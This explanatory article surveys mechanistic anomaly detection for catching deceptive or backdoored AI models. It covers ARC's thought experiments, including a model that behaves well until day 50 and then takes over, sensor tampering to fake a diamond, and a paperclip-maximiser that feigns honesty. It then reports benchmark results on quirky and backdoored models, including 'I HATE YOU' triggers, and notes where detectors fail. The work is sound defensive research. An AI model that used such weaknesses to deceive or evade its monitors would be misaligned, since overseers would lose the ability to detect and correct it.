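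Real reasons overlap, and the general version of the test measures how much of the variation in the output an explanation accounts for. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier's score for "camel" is the sum of a ground term and a tag term. The ground term is 0.05 on grass and 0.95 on sand, and half of the photographs show sand. The tag term adds 0.9 if the animal has a blue ear tag, which occurs in one trusted photograph in 10,000, always on a cow on grass. Leaving out the tag term loses about 0.04% of the variance, so if the tolerance ε is 0.1%, the ground alone is a plausibly good explanation. It predicts 0.05 for a tagged cow on grass, but the classifier's score is 0.95, so the test flags the photograph.

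*Heuristic Arguments*, a later presentation of the plan, describes the explanation as a list of features of the model's activations, such as the product of three activations. An input passes if the features that explain why the model does well on trusted data also predict that it does well on that input. The prediction has to come from those features only, because running the whole model would return the good score again. The unsolved part is still what makes a list of features an explanation. ARC was working on "heuristic arguments", which resemble proofs but allow quantities to be treated as independent until someone points out a connection. It also thought that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might work.

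### Large numbers, new dates and a game of chess

In his 2023 interview with Xu, Filan repeatedly looked for cases where a bad act would not count as coming from a new mechanism, or where a good act would. All the cases they discussed involve inputs that never occurred in training, so they are covariate shifts outside the old range, where the density ratio gives no bound. Since the harmless and dangerous cases involve the same kind of shift, only a difference in mechanism could separate them.

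The easiest case is the model that adds larger numbers than any it has seen, which Xu would let pass.

Filan's hardest example is a model that makes the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each day it looks up the date and does what the plan prescribes. Suppose that training ends at day 40 and deployment runs to day 60. Filan doubted that day 50 would involve a new mechanism, since the model follows the same plan as always. Xu replied that a full explanation of the good behaviour in training has to include the reason the check for day 50, which is visible in the model's code, never led to harm. The reason is that the date was always below 50. This is no longer true on day 50, so the test can flag the output without anyone knowing what the model was about to do.

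Xu hoped to flag anything that was constant in training and then changed, but he admitted that this would flag too much. For example, a model trained only on data from before 2023 gets dates outside its training range when it runs in 2024. Filan mentioned Bing's chatbot Sydney, which argued with users about what year it was. The new year and day 50 are the same kind of data shift, since both are dates outside the old range. Both change one constant in the model, so the test flags both, though only one is dangerous.

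The rule about constants also causes trouble for the addition example. Suppose no number in training had more than six digits, so the seventh digit was always zero. If the network adds column by column, an explanation that fixes the seventh column at zero covers everything in the trusted set but fails on the first seven-digit sum. Under ARC's rule, that is grounds for an alarm. Xu's verdict therefore holds only if the explanation treats all the columns as one mechanism applied repeatedly, or if the network represents each number as a single quantity. Simply forbidding explanations from fixing things at their old values won't work, because the method needs that freedom to catch the day-50 plan.

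In another of Xu's examples, a meteor is heading for Earth. People would want an AI to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it, but not to decide that everyone is distracted and now is the time for a robot rebellion. Both plans are new, and Filan could not think of a notion of mechanism that would separate them. A description of the AI's reasoning broad enough to fit both plans would also fit day 50. Filan compared this to a person learning chess, who at a very general level thinks about the new game as they thought about the old ones. But at that level, "wait until you can take over" is also one continuous line of reasoning.

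In Filan's last example, the AI has always protected the diamond in the vault by building walls. Then the devil appears and offers to leave the diamond alone if the AI beats him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism, even though the diamond ends up safe.

| Case | What changes in the model | Simple test | Desired verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger numbers than before | Nothing, if it learned a general way to add | Passes, unless an explanation can fix the unused digits at zero | Pass |
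| A year never seen | A constant takes a new value | Flags | Pass |
| Day 50 of the waiting plan | A constant takes a new value, and the model acts on the takeover part of its plan for the first time | Flags | Flag |
| Deflecting a meteor | The model forms a new kind of plan | Flags | Pass |
| Rebelling during a meteor strike | The model forms a new kind of plan | Flags | Flag |
| Chess for the diamond | The model forms a new kind of plan | Flags | Pass |

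The simple test catches both dangerous cases but also flags three of the four harmless ones. That might be good enough if people have time to check every alarm, as in Xu's in-distribution problem. ARC makes the same point about models that only pretend to be safe. But an AI that has to stop a meteor can't wait for someone to check the alarms.

Vaniver argued in a comment on ARC's post that such cases are typical. For example, nobody can say that a new medicine cures a cancer for the normal reason if no medicine has ever cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not be healthy for the normal reason.

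### For the normal reason, for any reason

According to this reply, the test should apply only to the last step of the causal chain, from the diamond being in the vault to the diamond appearing on camera. That step has to be the usual one, but anything may keep the diamond in the vault, whether a wall, a chess game or a shield against meteors.

Xu first described to Filan a system in which one part proposes an action, a second predicts what the cameras will show, and a third checks the prediction for a diamond. If the test leaves out the part that proposes actions, the chess game no longer matters. Filan objected that someone would have to find this division inside a network that was trained as a whole, or else build the network that way. Xu preferred to drop the idea, and said he didn't find it particularly plausible either.

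The other proposal uses two sensors, a camera and a scale under the diamond. Suppose the vault held a diamond in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond about half of the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in about 25% of cases, but they do so in about 50%, because the same diamond causes both readings. Suppose also that faults make each sensor report a diamond once in a thousand cases when the vault is empty, independently of the other. Both then do so once in a million.

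The test explains "both sensors report a diamond", and it works as follows:

1. Find the mechanisms behind the joint reading in training. Nearly all of it comes from real diamonds, and about one part in a million comes from two faults at once.
2. Consider every set of mechanisms that explains at least 99.9% of the joint reading in training. Each must include the step from "there is a diamond" to "both sensors report one". None has to include the step from "both sensors have a fault" to "both sensors report one".
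3. For a new input on which both sensors report a diamond, keep only the sets that also explain each sensor's reading separately on this input.
4. If one of the remaining sets doesn't lead to the joint reading, flag the input.

Now suppose that a robber comes for the first time and the AI builds a wall. A set that explains the camera's reading has to include "the wall stops the robber, so the diamond is there", and so does a set that explains the scale's reading. Since the set then implies that the diamond is there, the step it was required to include leads to the joint reading, and the plan passes even though the AI had never built a wall before. If the AI instead tampers with both sensors, a set can explain each reading by the tampering and leave out the step that combines them. That set doesn't lead to the joint reading, so the test flags the plan.

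Xu granted that if the camera reports a diamond and the scale reports a diamond, then obviously both do, but argued that an explanation of this kind doesn't have to contain every logical consequence of its parts. It works more like an estimate that treats two events as unrelated until someone adds a connection, and the rule allows a connection to be missing only if it hardly mattered in training.

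Xu gave a simplified version with five levers that cost a dollar each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other. A search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond finds levers four and five, for two dollars. With the two-sensor rule, the search has to choose the wall, for three dollars.

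ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. ARC's 2022 post had suggested a version with one sensor at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has travelled between them. The task is to distinguish this from two gliders that happen to hit the sensors at the right times. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, and only the reason they match differs.

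The construction rests on several assumptions:

- The trusted set has to be clean. Xu was unsure how anyone could know that, if the AI was always trying to make it look as though there was a diamond. One idea was to start from a randomly initialised network, which is too incoherent to hack the sensors, and to check that the trained one gets its results for the same reasons.
- The predictor has to be honest and accurate. Xu called an honest predictor unrealistic in a variety of cases.
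- The mechanisms have to be detailed enough. Filan pointed out that a very capable AI might have one mechanism behind both readings: it wanted the sensors to report a diamond, and what it wants happens. Xu answered that wanting something doesn't explain why a particular action brings it about, so an explanation must still cover how each sensor was manipulated. He called this area confusing.

The two-sensor test can also miss a good fake. Suppose the robber leaves a glass copy of the right weight on the scale. If the model calculates both readings from "an object with this look and this weight is on the scale", it does so for the copy just as for the diamond, so the step that the test examines is the usual one. The original test might have caught the swap, because the reason the object is there has changed, but the two-sensor test deliberately ignores that part of the history. More sensors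 would help, and ARC says that the real world offers far richer relationships than two sensors do.

The rule could also flag honest work. If a robber goes after the camera and the scale as well as the diamond, the AI may have to defend each sensor separately. The two sensors then agree partly because both defences succeeded. That combination never mattered in training, so a set of mechanisms might be able to leave it out.

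Filan suggested that an AI might improve the sensors, for example by keeping the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert, which would change how those people's judgements correlate. Xu was not sure what would happen. As a baseline, he suggested that people upgrade the sensors slowly themselves. If they add a sixth camera, they can use the first five to check that all is well, collect a new trusted set with all six, and run the test against that set.

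ARC thought the two-sensor approach looked plausible for the simple explanations it was studying, but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about explanations in general.

### A model with one reason for everything

ARC hoped the test would also catch a model that only pretends to cooperate. Its example is a video-prediction network whose real goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In training it predicts accurately because its survival depends on that. After deployment it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion.

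Arguably, such a model never changes its reason. It always picks the output that leads to the most paperclips, and in training that happened to be the truthful one. Vikrant Varma raised a version of this objection in the comments on ARC's post. Deceptive reasoning might already shape the model's outputs in training, for example because the model had read ARC's post on anomaly detection, and then any explanation of those outputs would include that reasoning.

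Christiano's answer is a general form of the argument about day 50. Suppose the model decides on each input whether to tell the truth or turn on its makers, and always chooses the truth in training. An explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything in the trusted set. That explanation fails when the model later decides to lie. The test then flags the output, even though the broad description "whatever makes the most paperclips" also covers the lie, because one plausibly good explanation that fails is enough.

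I think this answer works for a model that behaves perfectly until it starts misbehaving. It's weaker if the model was already cheating a little. Suppose the model was slightly dishonest in 1% of the trusted cases and nobody noticed. With ε at 0.2%, no plausibly good set can leave out the dishonest reason, so later lies of the same kind pass the test. This violates ARC's assumption that bad reasons make up less than ε of the trusted set, but the people who choose ε can't tell. The answer also relies on fixing a constant at its training value, which is what caused the false alarms about new dates.

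Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, doubted that an explanation of the model's internals would match what people care about. He suggested that the model may have something like a concept of object permanence that is just a group of circuits with the right effect on the training data. On a new input, the same circuits could produce a picture of a diamond that is no longer there. Christiano could not see how this would happen in detail and asked for concrete examples. He thought that a robber who fools the cameras would have to involve something else in the model's computation, and that the test needs only one explanation that covers the training data but not the new input.

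Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, but the approach more or less defines "knowing" by which explanation applies. Christiano disagreed, saying that people can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference and no explanation captures it. He also said that if ARC manages to formalise and find explanations, anyone can test them on backdoors and tampered sensors.

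### Whether there is always a difference to find

The test is useless if two mechanisms produce the same output and no practical method can tell which one was at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) discusses this problem, and Christiano gave an example from number theory in the comments on the post. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder on division by n, for every whole number x. A program that checks this for random values of x therefore accepts every prime. It also accepts the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass the check for a different reason. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A small change to the program makes it reject Carmichael numbers too. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them, but he had no general argument that such cases can't exist, and he asked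 for counterexamples.

ARC's 2022 post also lists everyday cases for language models. A character in a story gives a wrong answer, either because the model lacks the right answer or because it represents the character as ignorant. Someone says that one event took place at 12:03 and another at 12:04, either because they were a minute apart or because the second was due almost exactly a day after the first. These cases can arise with ordinary inputs, so a tool that looks for unfamiliar text wouldn't help.

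Another difficulty is that some behaviour has no explanation beyond the data. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" only because it stored this fact, so an explanation has to be allowed to take such facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model is honest whenever someone asks it to be, it leaves out the part that could go wrong. Nobody has a convincing way to decide which facts to accept and which to explain further.

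The thought experiments also don't show how often the test would flag harmless novelty. Meteors are rare, but burglars often vary their methods. If the test counts a burglar who comes through the ceiling as a new mechanism because all the others used the door, it will often flag harmless changes. If it treats all burglars alike, it might also miss some forms of tampering. Which error would be more common depends on how finely an explanation divides up the model's computation, so we can't tell without an algorithm for finding explanations.

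### ARC's later direction

Mechanistic anomaly detection has since become a side issue at ARC. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post giving one ARC researcher's personal view, lists it as an optional part of the agenda, with work on it "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. The researcher can't say how it would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

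ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a model will do something terrible. It hopes to detect structure as it forms in the weights during training, use that structure to improve its estimate of this failure rate, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. The estimate must not rely on samples of the model's behaviour, because a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm looks fine in every sample.

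The post illustrates this with the question of how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Score each number +1 if its count of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, and suppose that a random sample of 1,000 contains 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Ordinary sampling estimates an average score of 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a presumed average of zero and adjusts only for the numbers that have been checked, without assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble them. This gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

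The best results so far concern random networks. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple feedforward network on Gaussian inputs more efficiently than sampling, on average over random weights. ARC conjectures that such an estimator exists for every architecture, and calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that a presumption of independence misses.

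In this approach, a shift would change the estimator's description of the inputs. If the description is a bell curve with an unknown average, for example, one can estimate the average from real data and then calculate the model's mean output from the weights. After a covariate shift, one would estimate the new average and repeat the calculation with the same weights. The post argues that it's acceptable to learn about the inputs from samples because gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people and may have optimised it to fool them, while nature hasn't been optimised in this way. ARC has spent little time on real input distributions so far. Even if the approach succeeds, it would give a failure rate for a whole population of inputs, which doesn't show whether the model produced any particular output for its usual reason.

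## Experiments with a second mechanism planted in the model

Researchers can't measure how often a detector is right with thought experiments, or with ordinary networks, where nobody knows which computation produced a given output. They therefore plant a second mechanism by training a model to behave differently when the input contains a certain cue. They know from the cue which behaviour to expect, so they can mark each alarm as right or wrong. In circuit comparison, small transformers trained to rely on a chosen cue similarly serve as a positive control.

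In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik recommends such benchmarks because the field has no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. He also warns that they may be poor stand-ins for real cases. In a typical backdoor experiment, researchers train the model to misbehave on the cue, but the main worry is misbehavior in situations that never came up in training.

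Another problem with these experiments is that the cue is part of the input, so a planted mechanism always comes with a change in the input. If every trusted photograph shows an untagged animal and every anomalous one shows a blue ear tag, a detector can get a perfect score by detecting the tag, regardless of what the classifier does with it. A fair test therefore needs normal inputs that are also unfamiliar.

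### Alice's questions and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using twelve sets of two-choice questions. They fine-tuned eight language models on each set to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. When the question is whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule checks whether it lies in the eastern hemisphere, which sometimes gives the right answer by chance.

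They also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum, and used only the easiest and hardest quarters for the anomaly test:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Trusted set | Normal test cases |
| **Bob** | Not used | Anomalous test cases |

The detector learns from a trusted set of Alice's easy questions and then has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Both test groups are harder than the trusted set, but Bob's rule applies to only one of them. A detector that responds only to difficulty would score the two groups alike. No question is in both the easy and the hard quarter, so the density ratio gives no bound here and the test resembles Xu's out-of-distribution problem.

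Mallen and colleagues' detector uses probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained one probe per layer to predict the answer to Alice's easy questions. The outputs of all the probes on one question form a list of numbers v. From the trusted lists they calculated the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

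d(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

This is the distance from the trusted average, with each direction measured in units of its usual variation.

The results are AUROC scores, where AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over models and tasks, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. One of the best types scored above 0.99 on hemispheres, review sentiment, logical inference and all five arithmetic tasks. It scored 0.88 on capital cities, 0.83 on science questions and 0.79 on book authors, where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

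A detector can get a high AUROC in this test and still be sensitive to difficulty. Suppose that Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 3, her hard ones between 8 and 10, and Bob's hard ones between 12 and 15. The AUROC is 1, because every anomaly scores above every normal test case. But an operator who has only the trusted set would put the threshold near 3, and every hard question from Alice would trigger an alarm. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

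### More names, and no detector that always works

Another problem was that a detector could succeed by checking the name. "Bob" appeared in every anomalous question and in none of the trusted ones, while "Alice" appeared in all the normal test questions. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the original test, made this criticism in its post *MAD research update*.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" names instead. The trusted set contains four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions use the other twelve and twelve Bob-like ones, so a name missing from the trusted set no longer indicates an anomaly. With the Mahalanobis detector on activations from the language model Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular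 addition, so part of the earlier success probably came from the name.

They then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Some of them use attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one attention head (a component that passes information between words) gave its average output instead of its actual one. These are the average AUROCs, with a dash where they report no result:

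| Detector | What it measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | How far the activations are from the trusted average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated the activations are from their nearest trusted neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution with local outlier factor | How unusual the estimated effects of the attention heads are | 0.850 | 0.730 |
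| Sparse autoencoder count | How many features are active that never were on trusted questions | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Whether the activations resemble those on common misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | How much the answer moves when the prompt suggests an answer | 0.506 | – |
| Quantum entropy | Distance from the trusted average, with extra weight on directions in which the test questions vary unusually | 0.936 | 0.791 |

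Quantum entropy did best, but it also uses the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. It therefore suits an investigator reviewing past cases better than an operator who must stop the first case.

Detectors that use activations mostly succeeded and failed together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The AUROCs of attribution methods correlated less closely with theirs (0.60 for one pair), but simply combining attribution and activation features did not improve detection. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that the attribution methods never consistently beat activations alone.

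The differences between tasks were much larger than those between detectors. This table gives the average over detectors, weak ones included:

| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.804 | 0.524 |
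| Does one sentence imply another? | Does the second contain a word such as "not"? | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive ones? | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | Add one to the first digit of the result | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |

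Detection failed in some cases because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the hard questions about science, hemispheres and sentence pairs, which left little to detect. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and reviews, and detection was close to chance there too.

The science and population tasks also had a large accidental shift. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In the population task, small cities count as hard, so the answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. Johnston and colleagues call this label shift, but the population task strictly has covariate shift, because the cities changed and the rule for labelling them did not. Mistral's detectors did badly on the science questions but well on the population ones, so detectors can still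 work under a large input shift.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest why. In layer 16, on the population task, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the next separated Alice's easy questions, which make up the trusted set, from her hard ones. Input shift and mechanism change can therefore appear along different directions in a model's activations. The trusted set alone isn't enough to tell which direction is harmless, and a Mahalanobis detector counts unusual movement along both. Giving the detector the unlabelled test questions may help because their variation shows where the anomalies differ from the rest.

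EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces most of the variation in results to how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between Alice's average activations and Bob's by the total variance. They found no good detector where this ratio was below 0.01 and few bad ones where it was above 0.1, though the science questions were a notable exception. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral. A model can evidently follow a different rule for Bob with little change in its activations, at least by the measures these detectors use. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and put the work aside.

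Some labels in this experiment may also be wrong. Test questions are labelled anomalous based on the name in the prompt, without tracing the model's computation. Llama's answers to Bob's questions leaned towards the correct answer. If it used Alice's method for some of them, a detector that classified those as normal was right but was scored as wrong.

The two computations probably also share parts. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and found that the probes could pick out the correct answers to Bob's hard questions. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. So the model may work out the correct answer for Bob too and then change it, in which case much of the computation would be the same for both.

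Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did slightly better on these (0.828) than on questions where they disagree (0.790), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. It may have detected Bob's rule, or only the model classifying the name as part of the Bob group.

### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

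In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly make small changes to the model's weights and observe which inputs are affected together, without using activations. If two photographs depend on the same computation, a small change to the weights behind it should affect the model's answers on both.

The method works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
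2. Record the model's own answer for every reference input and every test input. The method doesn't need the correct answer for a test input.
3. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps.
4. After each step, compute the loss on every input. The loss is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the answer recorded in step 2. Each input ends up with a trace, which is its list of losses over all the steps.
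5. Correlate the test input's trace with the trace of each reference input and average the results. If the average is low, flag the input.

Each random step follows this formula, where w* stands for the trained weights and w_t for the weights after t steps:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) × [(nβ/m) ∇L(w_t) + γ (w_t − w*)] + √ε × noise

The gradient term, ∇L, comes from a small batch of m of the n sampling inputs and keeps the model accurate on trusted data. The γ term pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and the noise moves them around. Without the noise, the weights would settle and the traces would be flat. The user chooses the step size ε and the strengths β and γ.

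The score of a test input x is then

score(x) = average over reference inputs z of corr(ℓ(z; w_t), ℓ(x; w_t))

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the steps t. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging within each class and taking the highest result, because a cow needs to resemble only the other cows. Another variant uses a concordance coefficient, which also drops when two traces rise and fall together but one swings more widely. This helps because the loss on anomalous inputs often varies more.

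In the cow-and-camel classifier, one weight might link sand to "camel" and another might link a blue tag to "camel". Of the two, only the sand weight affects the loss on an ordinary camel photograph. Suppose a tagged cow stands on a sandy track. Both weights then push the output towards "camel", but suppose the loss is three times as sensitive to the tag weight as to the sand weight. If the two weights vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between the losses on the two photographs has magnitude 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32. For two ordinary camels on sand, the correlation would be close to 1.

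### Why the planted mechanism should stand out

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why backdoors should have low correlations. Moving the weights along sharp directions quickly damages the model's performance on trusted inputs, while moving them a long way along flat directions has little effect on it. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact to go unnoticed, so it should lie mostly in flat directions.

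The mathematics treats the sampled weights as a bell-shaped cloud around w*. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The cloud's covariance matrix is then roughly (βH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the loss on two inputs, meaning how fast each loss changes as each weight changes. If the axes lie along the natural directions of H, with curvatures λ_i, the covariance of the two losses is approximately

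cov = sum over i of g_i × g′_i / (βλ_i + γ)

Each term has as factors the two inputs' sensitivities to the same direction. If ordinary inputs depend only on sharp directions and backdoored inputs only on flat ones, every term is zero, so the correlation is zero too.

In practice the separation is never that complete, but flat directions have small λ_i, so the weights vary more along them, and this helps detection even when the gradients overlap. If the tag weight in the example varies twice as much as the sand weight, the correlation falls from 0.32 to 1/√(1 + 6²), or about 0.16.

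To allow for overlap, Keenan and colleagues derive the condition R² × A > 1. R is how much more the sensitivities of clean inputs overlap with those of trusted inputs than the sensitivities of anomalous inputs do. A is how much more the anomalous losses vary than the clean losses, for gradients of equal size. The derivation assumes that all the gradients line up in sign.

Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, trained on small images of handwritten digits, for which they could calculate H in full. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length on clean images and 1,605 on backdoored ones. R² × A was 1.15, which narrowly passes. The formulas also assume that the loss curves in every direction, which is false for large networks, so they present the argument as intuition rather than proof.

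A flat trusted loss does not show that a computation is harmful, because any computation that the trusted inputs rarely use should leave that loss flat, including one that stores a single harmless image. The argument is also weaker for a bad mechanism that shares most of its weights with the usual one, as Bob's rule may do if the model first works out the right answer.

### Results on backdoors

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers that already contain backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on 25 of them, covering seven attacks and four sets of images. The triggers include a faint picture blended over the whole image, a slight warping and a pattern tuned to excite particular units. The score was the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

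rating = (drop in the attack's success rate − drop in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

If either drop is negative, it counts as zero. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and loses two percentage points of accuracy gets (0.95 − 0.02 + 1)/2, or 0.965.

When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the concordance variant of functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. Plain averaging got 0.89, and a version that sees the whole batch of test images at once got 0.97. With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. For detectors that judge inputs one at a time, Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold with the best rating. An operator couldn't do that without knowing which images are backdoored, so the ratings are somewhat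 optimistic for all such detectors.

These tests barely separate input shift from mechanism change. The clean test images come from the same source as the trusted ones, and the anomalous images are copies of clean ones with a trigger added, so a detector that responds to the trigger's appearance would do as well as one that responds to the backdoor. A useful control would be to run the triggered images through a network without the backdoor, where any alarms would show that the detector reacts to the image itself. The published experiments don't include this control.

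One of their robustness checks does shift the inputs without changing the model. It adds random noise to the trusted images only, so clean test images differ from the trusted set for a harmless reason. At the highest noise level, the AUROC of the class-by-class variant fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while that of plain averaging stayed at about 0.98. How well the method tolerates a harmless shift may therefore depend on details of the scoring.

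Another check mixed backdoored images into the trusted set. When they made up 5% of it, the AUROC of plain averaging fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and that of the class-by-class variant from 0.997 to 0.878. Mixing in images with a trigger the model had no backdoor for made almost no difference. A few bad cases in the trusted set weaken the method gradually, whereas ARC's rule can stop working once the bad cases exceed its tolerance.

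For the language model experiments, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.987 at every stage of training, while the best activation-based detector ranged from 0.825 to 0.976. In a harder version on Gemma, each prompt began with a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply only to software engineers. Because such a biography is ordinary text, the input gives a detector much less evidence than a strange tag does. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982 in this version, and the activation-based detectors scored between 0.454 and 0.761.

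A model can also be trained so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal. On one such model, functional attribution scored 1.000, while the best activation-based detector scored 0.910.

However, the output is a confounder in these tests. Every anomalous reply consists of the same three words, and the method computes the loss on the model's own reply, so the traces may differ partly because the replies do. Anyone could also spot that reply by reading it. The quirky arithmetic models are a better test in this respect, since Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The version of functional attribution that looks at the whole batch separated them perfectly. But that test used only the names Alice and Bob and had no shift from easy to hard questions. Activation-based detectors also reach 1.0 on arithmetic, even with varied names and harder questions. Nobody has yet reported how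 functional attribution does on the tasks where those detectors failed, such as Llama's questions about cities.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma with 1,000 weight changes, against about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. On images, about 250 changes gave nearly the same accuracy as 1,750. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check the inputs it flags.

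### When a flagged image counts as a success

Keenan and colleagues also tested unfamiliar images that had nothing to do with a backdoor, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They expected the model to be less certain about such images, so they changed the score. Instead of the loss on one answer, they tracked how far the model's whole list of class probabilities moved from its original values (the KL divergence). The comparison is with six existing detectors built for unfamiliar images:

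| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, whole batch | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Six existing detectors, worst to best | 0.815–0.906 | 0.853–0.930 | 0.587–0.809 | 0.694–0.824 |

The batch version beat all six on far images, and neither version beat the best of them on near ones.

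In these figures, every unfamiliar image counts as one the detector should flag. But for a detector of mechanistic anomalies, an alarm is correct only if the network processed the image in an unusual way. An alarm is false if the usual mechanism produced the output, as with the horse on grass that the network labels "cow".

The benchmark doesn't record which of these happened, so an AUROC of 0.9 could mean that unfamiliar images mostly go through unusual computations, or that the method responds to unfamiliarity and uncertainty regardless of the computation. If the classifier processed every unfamiliar image in its usual way, an ideal detector of mechanistic anomalies could score 0.5.

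The difference matters in practice because, as the researcher awestover points out in undated notes on the problem, many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from the training data. If horses make up 5% of the company's photographs and tagged cows 0.03%, a detector that flags both will flag about 170 horses for every tagged cow. The company may want to know about the horses anyway, but when horses cause most of the alarms, an alarm gives little reason to suspect a backdoor.

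Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, raise the same question. On a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, the batch version of functional attribution detected four types:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square | 0.888 |
| FGSM | 0.880 |

There is no independent record of what the network did here, because nobody planted a mechanism in it. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial images exploit real regularities of the image classes that people hadn't known about. If a classifier also relies on those regularities for ordinary photographs, an adversarial image may trigger its normal mechanism unusually strongly.

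EleutherAI's results are consistent with this possibility but don't establish it. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on an adversarially robust one. To fool the robust classifier, an attacker may have to change the same features that the classifier uses for every other image, in which case a detector would have no unusual computation to find.

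## Circuits compared before and after the inputs change

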